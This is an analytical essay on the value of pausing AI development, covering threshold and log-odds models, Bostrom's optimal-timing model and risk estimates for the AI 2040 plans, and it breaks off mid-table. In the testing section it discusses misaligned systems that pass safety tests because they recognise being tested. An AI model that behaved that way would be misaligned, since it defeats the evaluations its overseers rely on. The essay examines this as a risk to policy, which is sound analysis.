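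## What an unknown threshold does to the value of a month

A simpler defense of Scher and colleagues' hopes for a five-year pause works even if the threshold is perfectly sharp. Nobody knows how much work a solution takes. Someone may be certain that safety work achieves nothing until it reaches some total, but have little idea what that total is. For that person, every month of delay has some value, because the work might reach the total in that month.

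Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the reasoning in a series of posts for the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The posts deal with problems that people need to solve only once and can't easily compare with earlier ones, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a difficulty, D, and that spending less than D achieves nothing while spending D solves the whole problem. With hindsight, a graph of success against spending would jump from failure to success at D. Beforehand nobody knows the value of D, and averaging over its possible values gives a smooth curve.

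If F(t) is the probability that t months of work are enough, then:

**value of one more month = [F(t + 1) − F(t)] × (risk without a solution − small remaining risk)**

The part in square brackets is the probability that the threshold lies within the extra month. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next 24 months, and the risk is 60% without a solution and 5% with one. Each month then has a 1 in 24 chance of containing the threshold, and lowers the risk by about 2.3 percentage points. If everyone knew that a solution needed exactly 24 months, the first 23 months of delay would not lower the risk at all, and the last would lower it by 55 points. The total over two years is 55 points in both cases, so not knowing the threshold spreads out the value of the delay without adding to it.

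A month added to a one-year pause helps only if the safety work takes between 12 and 13 months, so the value of an extra month depends on how long the pause would have lasted without it.

### Counting progress in bits

A similar argument explains why two people with very different fears can agree about how useful a piece of research is. In a 2022 discussion of Yudkowsky's pessimism, one commenter supposed that alignment needs research above some threshold of quality. Nobody can predict exactly what quality researchers will reach, but the possibilities follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are a little fatter than those of the normal curve. More research moves the whole curve upwards. If m is the average quality, T the quality a solution needs and s a measure of the curve's width, then:

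**log-odds of success = (m − T) / s**

Research that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), whatever T is. An optimist who thinks T is low and a pessimist who thinks it is very high should therefore agree on how much the research raises the log-odds.

People usually count log-odds in bits. One bit of progress halves the odds of catastrophe, or equivalently doubles the odds of avoiding it.

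| Risk at the start | After 1 bit | After 3 bits | After 7 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 98% | 93% | 44% |

The commenter imagined a great success in understanding what an AI system knows about the world. Afterward, someone who had put the risk at 20% might put it at 10%, and someone who had put it at 99% might put it at 98%. Both changes are slightly more than one bit in log-odds, although the first lowers the estimate by ten percentage points and the second by only one.

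Another participant compared the situation to a plane crash at sea. The survivors know the shore is to the west but not how far. An optimist expects to swim a few miles and a pessimist a thousand. They agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west, but they disagree about whether they will arrive. In the same way, two people can agree that a year of delay would produce one bit of progress and still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile.

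One bit is worth most, about 17 percentage points, to someone who puts the risk near 59%. It is worth about one point to someone at 99% or 2%. So if everyone expects the same progress from a short delay, people with intermediate risk estimates have the strongest reason to want one.

People who disagree about the threshold might not expect the same progress, because that depends on how possible quality is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution and research raises the average by one standard deviation, someone who thinks the threshold is one standard deviation away expects the log odds of success to rise by 2.4 bits, while someone who thinks it is four away expects a rise of 5.4. The pessimist expects more progress in bits, but the probability they assign to success rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point, compared with 34 points for the optimist.

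That contrast is the main criticism of counting in bits. Yudkowsky recommended log-odds in 2022 partly because percentages are discouraging when survival is very unlikely. But because every bit counts the same, a gain can look substantial when it hardly changes the chance of survival. If the odds are a million to one against survival, reaching even odds takes about 20 bits, and the first ten leave the risk at 99.9%.

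Maximising bits can also lead to a bad choice between plans. If one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival and another is equally likely to give it 0.1% or 1%, the second is better, because it succeeds 0.55% of the time. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.3%, so anyone maximising average bits would reject it. Defenders of the measure reply that people should aim for the highest probability in the long run, and that bits are a good guide for now if more chances to gain them will follow, just as a sensible gambler stakes only part of a bankroll when there are more bets to come. This defence is weaker for a delay with a fixed end date, because no later months can build on the last one, so only its effect on the probability counts.

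### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

The logistic model describes progress from where people estimate they are now. Cotton-Barratt instead considers problems so poorly understood that people don't know whether they need ten units of work or ten thousand. His rough test is that nobody should be more than 30% confident that the difficulty lies between any given amount and ten times that amount.

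A simple way to represent this is to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, between the smallest amount of work that could plausibly be enough, x, and the largest, y. The chance of a solution by the time people have done z units of work is then:

**chance of a solution = ln(z / x) / ln(y / x)**

Under this formula, each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of a solution, so going from one month to two helps as much as going from 50 years to 100.

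Suppose, for illustration, that a solution needs between one month and 100 years of work. The first year then has a 35% chance of producing a solution, and the first ten years together have a 68% chance. The table compares a given year's chance of producing a solution as judged at the start with its chance as judged when that year begins and all earlier work has failed.

| Year of delay | Chance of a solution that year, judged at the start | Chance if all earlier years have failed |
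|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| 11 | 1.3% | 4.1% |

The figures in the last column are higher because they leave out the chance that earlier years succeed and make the later ones unnecessary. They apply to a government that has already waited ten years. With the same 60% and 5% risks, an eleventh year lowers the expected risk by about 2.3 percentage points. That is still well above Carlsmith's figures for background risk and ordinary deaths, which total 0.85% a year.

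In this example, giving up would never be sensible. The yearly chance of a solution falls to about 2.7% after 37 years and then rises again, because the formula guarantees a solution within a century. For people who know nothing about the scale of a problem, Cotton-Barratt describes an alternative, a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After z years without success, the chance per year is about α/z, where α is a constant that someone has to estimate. If α is 0.5, the chance of success in the next year is about 5% after ten years of failure, much the same as in the first model. After 50 years it is only 1%, compared with 2.9% in the first model. At 1%, another year would lower the risk by about half a percentage point, less than the 0.85% a year from background risk and ordinary deaths together. Whether a halt lasting decades stays worthwhile can therefore depend on a guess about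 the hardest cases, and decades of failure would do little to test that guess.

For a short pause, the lower limit matters far more. With a minimum of one month, a three-month pause has a 15% chance of producing a solution. With a minimum of six months, it has no chance, and even a year-long pause has only a 13% chance. The high return on early work therefore comes partly from assuming that a solution could be very close. Cotton-Barratt points out that people often know enough about a problem to rule this out, as they do with fusion.

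He also warns that the logarithmic model fails if part of the work is predictable and unavoidable. Suppose a method for aligning superintelligence would need five years of testing after someone thought of it. A four-year delay could not produce a solution, however lucky the researchers were, and most of the benefit would come in the years just after the fifth. Someone who thinks some experiments must be done in sequence should expect the curve to be flat at first, even if they otherwise don't know where the threshold is.

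### How much work a solution might need

Attempts to estimate the size of the problem start by comparing it with other large projects. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of possible difficulty that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem to impossible. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.) *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from early 2026, tries to put numbers on this scale, using AI models for rough estimates in person-years (one person working full time for a year).

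| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 person-years |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP so far | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment so far, since 2001 | 3,600 to 27,000 |

The essay guesses that alignment is harder than making steam engines safe, probably easier than Apollo, and 10% to 20% done. If the work so far comes to about 10,000 person-years, the middle of the range of estimates, the total would be 50,000 to 100,000. The percentage is the author's personal judgement, based on a survey of what the field has achieved, and the person-year counts are also rough. Different AI models gave quite different figures for the work done so far, and most of the steam-engine total comes from boiler inspectors, whose jobs began after much of the science was in place.

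Cotton-Barratt notes that in the logarithmic model, even a large mistake about the most work alignment could need rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten, because this upper limit enters the calculation through a logarithm. Suppose that 10,000 person-years have not been enough. If alignment could need at most 100,000, the next 1,000 have a 4% chance of producing a solution. If it could need as many as 3.5 million, about the size of the Apollo program, the chance is 1.6%. A 35-fold increase in the upper limit therefore reduces the value of the work by a factor of 2.5.

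The estimate of work already done makes a bigger difference. With the Apollo-sized limit, the next 1,000 person-years have a 3.6% chance of solving the problem if the field has done 3,600 so far, and 0.7% if it has done 27,000. The chance is lower after more work because, in this model, a long record of failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

Cotton-Barratt makes two exceptions. If a problem is probably impossible, like building a perpetual-motion machine, every figure is multiplied by the chance of ever solving it. If people can already see that no solution is near, as with sending humans to other stars, they are not yet on the sloping part of the curve. Yudkowsky's position on present methods resembles the second exception, so someone who shares it has no reason to accept the 1.6%.

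P versus NP shows another way for the estimates to mislead. Far fewer person-years have gone into it than into Apollo, and the essay guesses that solving it might take 6,000 to 60,000. But few people are able to do the work, and money can't quickly produce more of them. If alignment is like this, most of the person-years spent on it so far may not have brought a solution any closer. A delay would help only as far as it gave more time to the right few people, and a year in which thousands of others refined existing methods would add almost nothing. The essay argues that this is implausible, since safety work in most fields consists of adding precautions and fixing faults until a system is safe enough. In either case, automated researchers could change the estimates by supplying person-years much faster than people do.

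### If the delay ends first

The smooth curves describe what to expect before a delay begins. In the example where the first year has a 35% chance of success, a one-year pause cuts the expected risk by about 19 points. But under a pure threshold, if that year passes without reaching the threshold, the risk stays at 60%.

In Gan's model, research lowers the danger continuously, and a threshold appears only when a regulator sets a limit. Gan considers a legal ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, close to the 1% per company that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Without any safety research, the hazard from the strongest system in the scenario would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. This would take at least 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would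 take at least 34 months, more than the 30 that his deadline allows for all of development.

A regulator who doesn't know how productive the research is therefore faces a threshold at an unknown distance, much as in Cotton-Barratt's model. Any shortfall would break the promise to stay under the ceiling, but a laboratory that did only half of the required research would still have made its systems about 7.5 times less dangerous than if it had done none.

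Alignment could also consist of many problems instead of one. Cotton-Barratt treats such fields separately, since a single answer need not settle everything, and suggests that their returns may look logarithmic in hindsight as well as in advance. A delay that was cut short would then leave some of the problems solved. But he cautions that one part of a problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, in which case solving the others helps only a little.

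All these calculations assume that people will recognize a solution when they have one, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. They expect that humanity could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, as they explain in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* on their book's website. Without retries, they think even three hundred years would very probably end in agreement on a wrong answer. Their example is the old consensus that the Sun goes round the Earth, which survived until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, people would discover their mistake only through the catastrophe it caused.

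A comment under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes Yudkowsky as no longer believing that 30 to 50 years of hard work would be enough unless people first became more intelligent, because academia today can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. The commenter had asked him why, in that case, he relied so heavily on the argument that alignment is hard, since policymakers wouldn't be able to tell that he was right.

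The smooth curve leaves out false solutions, which lower the value of delay. Suppose the 35% in the first year is the chance that researchers agree on an answer, and that half of such answers are wrong. The chance of a real solution is then 17.5%, and the year lowers the expected risk by about 10 points instead of 19. There is also a 17.5% chance that governments wrongly believe the problem is solved and end the delay early, giving up the later years in which someone might have found the mistake.

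## The view that a short, well-timed pause is worth the most

A government that trusts a false solution ends its delay too early. It could also delay too long, because people die while they wait and safety research may go much faster at some stages than at others. Nick Bostrom (2026) models both factors in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people now alive.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill a patient who keeps putting surgery off. Waiting makes sense only while the surgeons are getting better fast enough. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it in full, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

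### What a year of waiting costs and gains

Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average if nobody built superintelligence. In his model, if a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

Suppose the risk of failure is p, and safety research lowers it at a rate of k a year, so a year of waiting removes about k × p. Someone who waits a year gains that year and a better chance of the 1,400 years, but has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and losing a future of 1,400 × (1 − p) years on average.

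**gain from waiting a year = 1 + 1,400 × k × p**

**cost of waiting a year = 35 × (1 − p)**

Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost, which is true when:

**p > 34 / (35 + 1,400k)**

If k is 0.1, the right-hand side is 19%. At a risk of 50%, a year of waiting gains about 71 years of life expectancy and loses about 17.5, so waiting is well worth it. After about nine and a half years, the risk has fallen to 19%, the gain and the loss are equal, and further waiting loses more than it gains.

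The appendix to the paper gives the same rule in a more general form. If m₀ is the yearly chance of death before a launch, m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch and r the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). Setting m₀ to 1/40 and m₁ to 1/1,400, then multiplying the top and bottom by 1,400, gives the formula above.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
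|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none |
| 0.1% | 93% | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is short when research is very fast, because the risk is soon low enough to proceed. It is also short, or zero, when research is very slow, because most people would die before the research helped them much. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and research is slow but not hopeless.

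One figure in this table differs from Bostrom's. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, his table gives 14.3 years, the same as for a starting risk of 80%. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the model and got 31.4 years. The formula in the appendix gives the same answer as the commenter, so Bostrom's figure is probably a copying mistake. The mistake doesn't change the general pattern, but it cuts the recommended wait by more than half in a case that matches what many pessimists believe.

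Other commenters complained that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, since a superintelligence might let people live far longer. Longer lifespans make little difference if research is progressing well. Even if successful launches made people immortal, the threshold at k = 0.1 would rise only from 19% to 20%.

### When a year brings no progress

If k is zero, the threshold is 34/35, or 97%. Someone who puts the risk at 99% and expects no progress should never want a launch, because each year of waiting gives people a year of life and takes away only about four months of life expectancy. This is why a strict believer in the threshold view could still be glad of a failed three-month pause. Below 97%, a year without progress leaves the people in the model worse off.

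The loss can be large. In the running example, the risk is 60%, and a one-year delay has a 20% chance of producing a solution that lowers it to 5%. Launching immediately gives people 560 years of life expectancy. For illustration, applying the model to the possible results of the year gives:

| Result of the year | Life expectancy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome is known | 697 years | +137 |
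| No solution, and the risk is still 60% | 547 years | −13 |
| No solution, but the risk has fallen to 50% | 684 years | +124 |

On this model, the delay is a good bet, but if it ends with neither a solution nor partial progress, people have lost 13 years of life expectancy. A fall in the risk of just under one percentage point would have made up for that loss, so even a delay that finds no solution can easily be worthwhile if the research lowers the risk slightly.

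That 13-year loss can become a gain depending on how people value the distant future, which safety research cannot settle. The basic model counts a year of life a thousand years from now as equal to one next year. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes a 1,400-year life worth about 33 years today and an ordinary 40-year one worth about 18. A launch with no prospect of further progress is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 18 in 33, so the highest acceptable risk of failure falls from 97% to 44%. At a risk of 60%, the failed year becomes a small gain. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk rises to 72% and the failed year is a loss again.

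A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that the advice to wait might repeat forever. If the model gives a three-year wait, and people run it again a year later with a new population that also has 40 years to live, it might give three years again. That doesn't happen while research is making progress, because the rule depends on the current risk, which is lower each time. It does happen if the risk is stuck above the threshold, which is why the answer in that case is never to launch.

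### Whose future counts

The most common objection is that the models leave out everyone who isn't alive yet. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that the models also leave out much of what living people care about, such as their children's happiness or the world not ending. Another commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

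Bostrom replied that he would not defend this as the right moral view overall. He sees it as one part of a more complicated view and thinks that part is worth working out separately. He also thinks that concern for family members may roughly cancel out, since old people who love their grandchildren would accept a later launch, and young people who love their grandparents would accept an earlier one. But that argument only covers relatives who are already alive.

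The commenter who found the mistake tested how much the answer depends on the restriction by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. A population that accepts 1,008 years instead can wait 11 years, and by then the risk has fallen to about 6%. The 10% sacrifice adds at least four years to the wait in every case in Bostrom's table. The short waits in the basic model therefore depend on people caring almost nothing about future generations.

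Another commenter pointed out that, under the restriction, the model gives the same score to a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone and to a launch that is certain to kill 30% of people and spare the rest. Most people would call the second launch monstrous, but it leaves survivors who can have descendants. Bostrom answered that there may be other moral reasons to treat the two differently, including the unequal outcomes of the second. That is true, but it is hard to see how those reasons could make the first launch acceptable.

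Bostrom cites a short 2021 model by Binder at the other extreme, in which only humanity's long-term survival matters. Humanity's chance of a good future is the chance of surviving background risks until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first chance and raises the second, so the best time to launch is when the two proportional changes are equal in size.

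If the background risk of extinction is b a year and the launch risk falls at a rate of k, this gives a simple rule:

**launch when the risk reaches b / (b + k)**

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and k is 0.1, people should again wait until the launch risk is about 1%. The table compares this answer with the one for people now alive. The middle row is an illustration, with Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% replaced by the actual rate of about 0.75% that Carlsmith uses.

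| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's long-term survival | 0.1% chance of extinction | 1% | 39 years |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.75% chance of death | 6% | 21 years |
| People now alive, in Bostrom's model | 2.5% chance of death | 19% | 9.5 years |

The difference between the last two rows comes from a simplification. A constant 2.5% annual chance of death gives the right average of 40 more years of life, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive will die decades from now. Fewer people would therefore die during a wait of a year or two than the model implies. Over 20 years, the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best wait for them is somewhere between the two figures. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick still have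 more reason than the young to want an early launch.

Binder's rule gives a very different result for a failed delay. At a risk of 60% and with no progress, a year of waiting cuts humanity's chance of a good future from 40% to 39.96%, and 20 such years would lower it by less than one percentage point. But the years themselves have no value under the rule, so someone who follows it and expects no progress should launch immediately, even at a 99% risk, since waiting only adds background risk. People who would rather live out their lives than take that gamble are using something closer to Bostrom's reasoning.

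A government that fears its own destruction would also use a higher figure than 0.1%. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of losing a nuclear war, it would launch its AI at a risk of 9% under the same rule, nine times the level that would be best for humanity.

### Why the pause should come late

Both rules so far assume that research progresses steadily, but Bostrom, like Larsen and colleagues, expects it to go fastest once researchers can study a powerful system and get help from it. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to slow as researchers use up the easy ideas.

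He divides the time after AGI arrives into four phases. The table shows how the risk would fall from 50% at the start of the first phase in one of his eight scenarios.

| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Moderate | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow | no limit | 2% | 17% after ten more years |

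The best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the fast phase. The first 3.6 months remove 15 percentage points of risk, while the five years of moderate progress remove only six. Under the basic formula, when risk is falling by 25% a year, waiting is worthwhile until risk is down to about 8%. When it is falling by only 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if risk is above about 32%. Risk is 26% at the end of the fast phase, so waiting stops being worthwhile at that point.

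A higher starting risk justifies a longer pause. If the risk is 80% when AGI arrives, it is still 42% at the end of the fast phase, and the best pause lasts 6.3 years, until the end of the moderate phase. If the starting risk is 5%, the best pause lasts 3.6 months.

These three lengths recur in Bostrom's results because he assumed that progress slows down at those points. Nobody has measured them. If the fast phase lasted three years instead of one, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would be 3.3 years. The models support pausing for as long as progress is fast, but we can't tell from them whether that means months or years.

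Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could choose how long the stage before AGI lasts. In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 50%, the best choice is to skip those five years, build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years. The launch then comes 3.7 years before AGI would normally have arrived. This is close to the opposite of the 2022 advice to start buying time early. But if the risk starts at 80% or more, the best choice is to take the full five years and then pause for at least two more.

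Speeding up in order to pause later is dangerous if the pause never comes. The companies and countries that have raced to AGI may be the least able to stop when they get there. Bostrom notes that nobody fully controls the timing and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban.

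Another gap concerns medical breakthroughs before the launch. If people's death rate before the launch fell to the level Bostrom expects after it, the best pause in the scenario above would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 when starting from a 50% risk, and to 18 years when starting from an 80% risk. A commenter objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, even though he says it could push the best launch date back considerably. Bostrom replied that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

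The falling risk curve could describe either steady partial progress or a growing chance of a complete solution. Both readings give a pause the same value beforehand, but they call for different decisions if it ends without a solution. Suppose 1.3 years have passed and nobody has found one. Someone who believes in partial progress thinks the risk is now 26% and should favour a launch, since waiting is worthwhile only when the risk is above 32%. Someone who thinks only a complete solution counts believes the risk is still 50%. If the chance of finding one is still 5% a year, that person should want to wait for the whole moderate phase, another five years. A short pause is therefore the right length for people who expect partial progress, but for the others it is right only if it produces a solution.

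### Letting test results decide

Nobody would know the risk as precisely as these models assume. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom supposes that the true risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. Tests like this are good at distinguishing terrible systems from decent ones, but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

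The seven values average 50%. Suppose researchers run one test as soon as the system exists. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the estimated risk to 20% and a failure raises it to 80%. In the basic model, with risk falling 10% a year, they would wait less than a year after a pass and almost 14 years after a failure.

With tests, the best plan is a policy for what to do after each result, rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people no longer hold back systems that have passed several tests. The average risk at launch rises from 15% to 17%, but people are still better off because they spend less time waiting.

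A delay could also help without making the system safer, because researchers might learn that it is much more dangerous than they thought and hold it back. Bostrom adds that this only works if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

A short pause for testing also helps only if the test results reflect how a system would behave after launch. Yudkowsky mainly worries that a misaligned system would behave well in any test it could recognise. Suppose the systems with a risk of 80% or more always pass because they know when someone is testing them. A pass would then raise the estimated risk slightly, from 50% to 51%. A policy of launching after a few passes would be worse than no testing, since it would release the most dangerous systems first.

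### Three plans for pausing near the end

Three recent plans would each delay developers as AI is becoming strong enough to matter most. They differ mainly in what ends the delay.

| Plan | What starts the delay | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* roadmap for a leading company | AI that could take over AI research and safety work | The company hands over, with most of its lead gone |
| Amodei's legal wait | A new model that is much stronger than the last | 60 to 90 days pass |
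| OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* | AI reaches an agreed limit | Developers show adequate safeguards |

The draft roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. Its writers assume that the company can't gain much safety in so little time, and they think an AI takeover may well happen anyway. The company keeps building stronger systems until it has one that could do nearly all further AI research and safety work if it were aligned. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make that system trustworthy enough to be handed that work. It has to keep some of the lead because the AI systems doing the work will also need time to proceed safely.

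The company would pause at the strongest system people can still control because that system will speed up safety work the most. This assumes that the danger before that point is fairly low. If the company can't control its systems all the way up to the planned stopping point, it may have to stop sooner, although the roadmap accepts some risk of losing control earlier in exchange for more time at the end. A company with an unusually large lead can also start the pause sooner. If security is so bad that Chinese developers are mostly copying American systems, the company could match their pace from the beginning with little loss. It might continue past the usual point if it could still control stronger systems and needed their help.

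Bostrom prefers this kind of pause to one that governments impose, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Its length therefore depends on the competitors, not on the risk. For illustration, at his assumed rates, a company that starts at a 50% risk would cut it to 45% by using one month of its lead, or to 33% by using six months. Both pauses are much shorter than the 1.3 years that he finds best.

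Amodei's wait has a fixed length but applies again with each much stronger model. His company, Anthropic, has started with a shorter one. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

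How much a wait of 60 to 90 days helps depends on what researchers can do in that time. At Bostrom's assumed rate for the weeks just after a new kind of system arrives, 14 days would lower a 50% risk to 48%, and 90 days would lower it to 37%. At his rate for ordinary progress, 10% a year, 90 days would lower it only to 49%. On this view, the wait comes at the right time, because researchers can study the strong model before it helps build a stronger one. But Amodei's figure applies to every large step, and no one knows which of those steps, if any, will bring the faster progress.

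Amodei says the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Lifland thinks this gets the timing wrong. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. An early pause gives time for diplomacy, so its value doesn't depend on a research windfall. Bostrom's phases leave out diplomacy, which may have to happen before AGI if a long pause is to follow.

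OpenAI's plan sets no fixed duration. In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as human abilities grew and people gained confidence in methods for safety, security and alignment. Altman and Brockman believe that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so solving alignment might not be enough to lift a limit.

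Of the three plans, this is the closest to Bostrom's version with tests, because the length of the delay depends on what researchers find. If they find nothing, the delay continues. OpenAI accepts that result and says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. In Bostrom's basic model, keeping that promise would leave people now alive worse off at any risk below 97%, though it would make sense to someone who cares enough about later generations. The plan also depends heavily on the evidence for the safeguards. If a misaligned system can pass the tests that lift a limit, the limit will delay careful developers whose systems openly fail and let the most dangerous system through.

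## The risk figures that published plans attach to delay

Like the roadmap for a leading company, *Comparing Possible Plans* is a supplement to *AI 2040*. In it, Eli Lifland estimates how likely people are to avoid a misaligned takeover under several plans, from a full-speed race to an international slowdown. Each plan gives the world a different amount of time, so we can use his estimates to calculate roughly how much a year of delay changes that likelihood.

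### The choice in 2029

The AI Futures Project recommends only one of these plans, but its story also covers the ones it hopes governments will avoid. The plans diverge in 2029, when a new American president has to respond to AI that is close to automating AI research.

Plan D is the race scenario. The president promises light regulation, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), and by early 2030 AI can automate coding and makes AI software research five times as fast as it is today. About a year later, AI is superintelligent and the speed-up is 10,000-fold. Plan D covers companies that spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, and Lifland calls anything less Plan E.

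In Plan C, the leading company spends some of its lead on safety. The president tries to reach a deal with China, but the talks fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The company then reluctantly pauses until its competitors catch up. Lifland counts any slowdown of at least a month as Plan C and adds a variant, C+, in which domestic regulation slows development by at least two months.

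In Plan B, the United States merges its leading AI projects and sabotages China's. Cyberattacks lead to physical attacks, and by 2031 the president faces pressure to either escalate towards war or hand over to AI systems.

The recommended plan, Plan A, is a verified slowdown. The United States and China declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and stop all new training for about a year, while existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030, after most of the world has joined the deal. Companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their systems, so rivals and outside auditors can spot dangerous practices. Governments hold back better algorithms but allow bigger computers, because a data centre can be switched off after it is built, while an algorithm can't be withdrawn once people know it. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field,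 and development stops at that level until 2040 while researchers work on alignment.

Plan A's deal works only if governments can find the chips. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the project estimates they could locate 98.5% of existing ones. Governments also need a safe way for the deal to fail. In a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that computing power keeps growing during a delay. If the deal collapsed, the race could restart with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power and go faster than the race the deal had prevented. Plan A therefore puts new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war.

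The story also includes Plan S, an open-ended halt like the one MIRI wants. The authors think it might be better than Plan A but expect it to collapse within about a decade. Lifland's comparison has no figures for Plan S.

### Lifland's estimates

Hamamoto, a consultant at a Japanese company, sets out Lifland's figures. The time is the length of the dangerous stage, from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over. Lifland assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029 and gives a median over the ways it might go. The last column is the range of odds that five of the six authors give for each plan actually happening.

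| Plan | Length of the dangerous stage | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| C: company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| B: sabotage | 2 years (cyberattacks only) or 3 (physical attacks) | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
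| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |

The ten-year delay in the story is how much later superintelligence arrives than it would have without a deal, while Plan A's six years are how long people have to handle AI that is already speeding up its own development.

Avoiding an AI takeover still leaves the dangers of concentrated power and war. Lifland thinks sabotage is more likely than domestic regulation to avoid a takeover, but gives both a 25% chance of a great future. Sabotage gains six to eighteen months more than regulation, but on these figures its other dangers cancel out the benefit.

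Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He also says the recommendation doesn't depend on the details. The calculations below therefore show what his judgements imply if taken literally.

### What each extra year seems to buy

The next table gives the gain in bits from replacing each plan with the next safer one, treating sabotage as a plan that lasts 2.5 years. As before, a gain of one bit halves the odds of catastrophe.

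| Move | Extra time | Gain in points | Points per year | Gain in bits | Bits per doubling of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to company spending its lead | 0.1 years | 15 | 150 | 1.0 | 7 |
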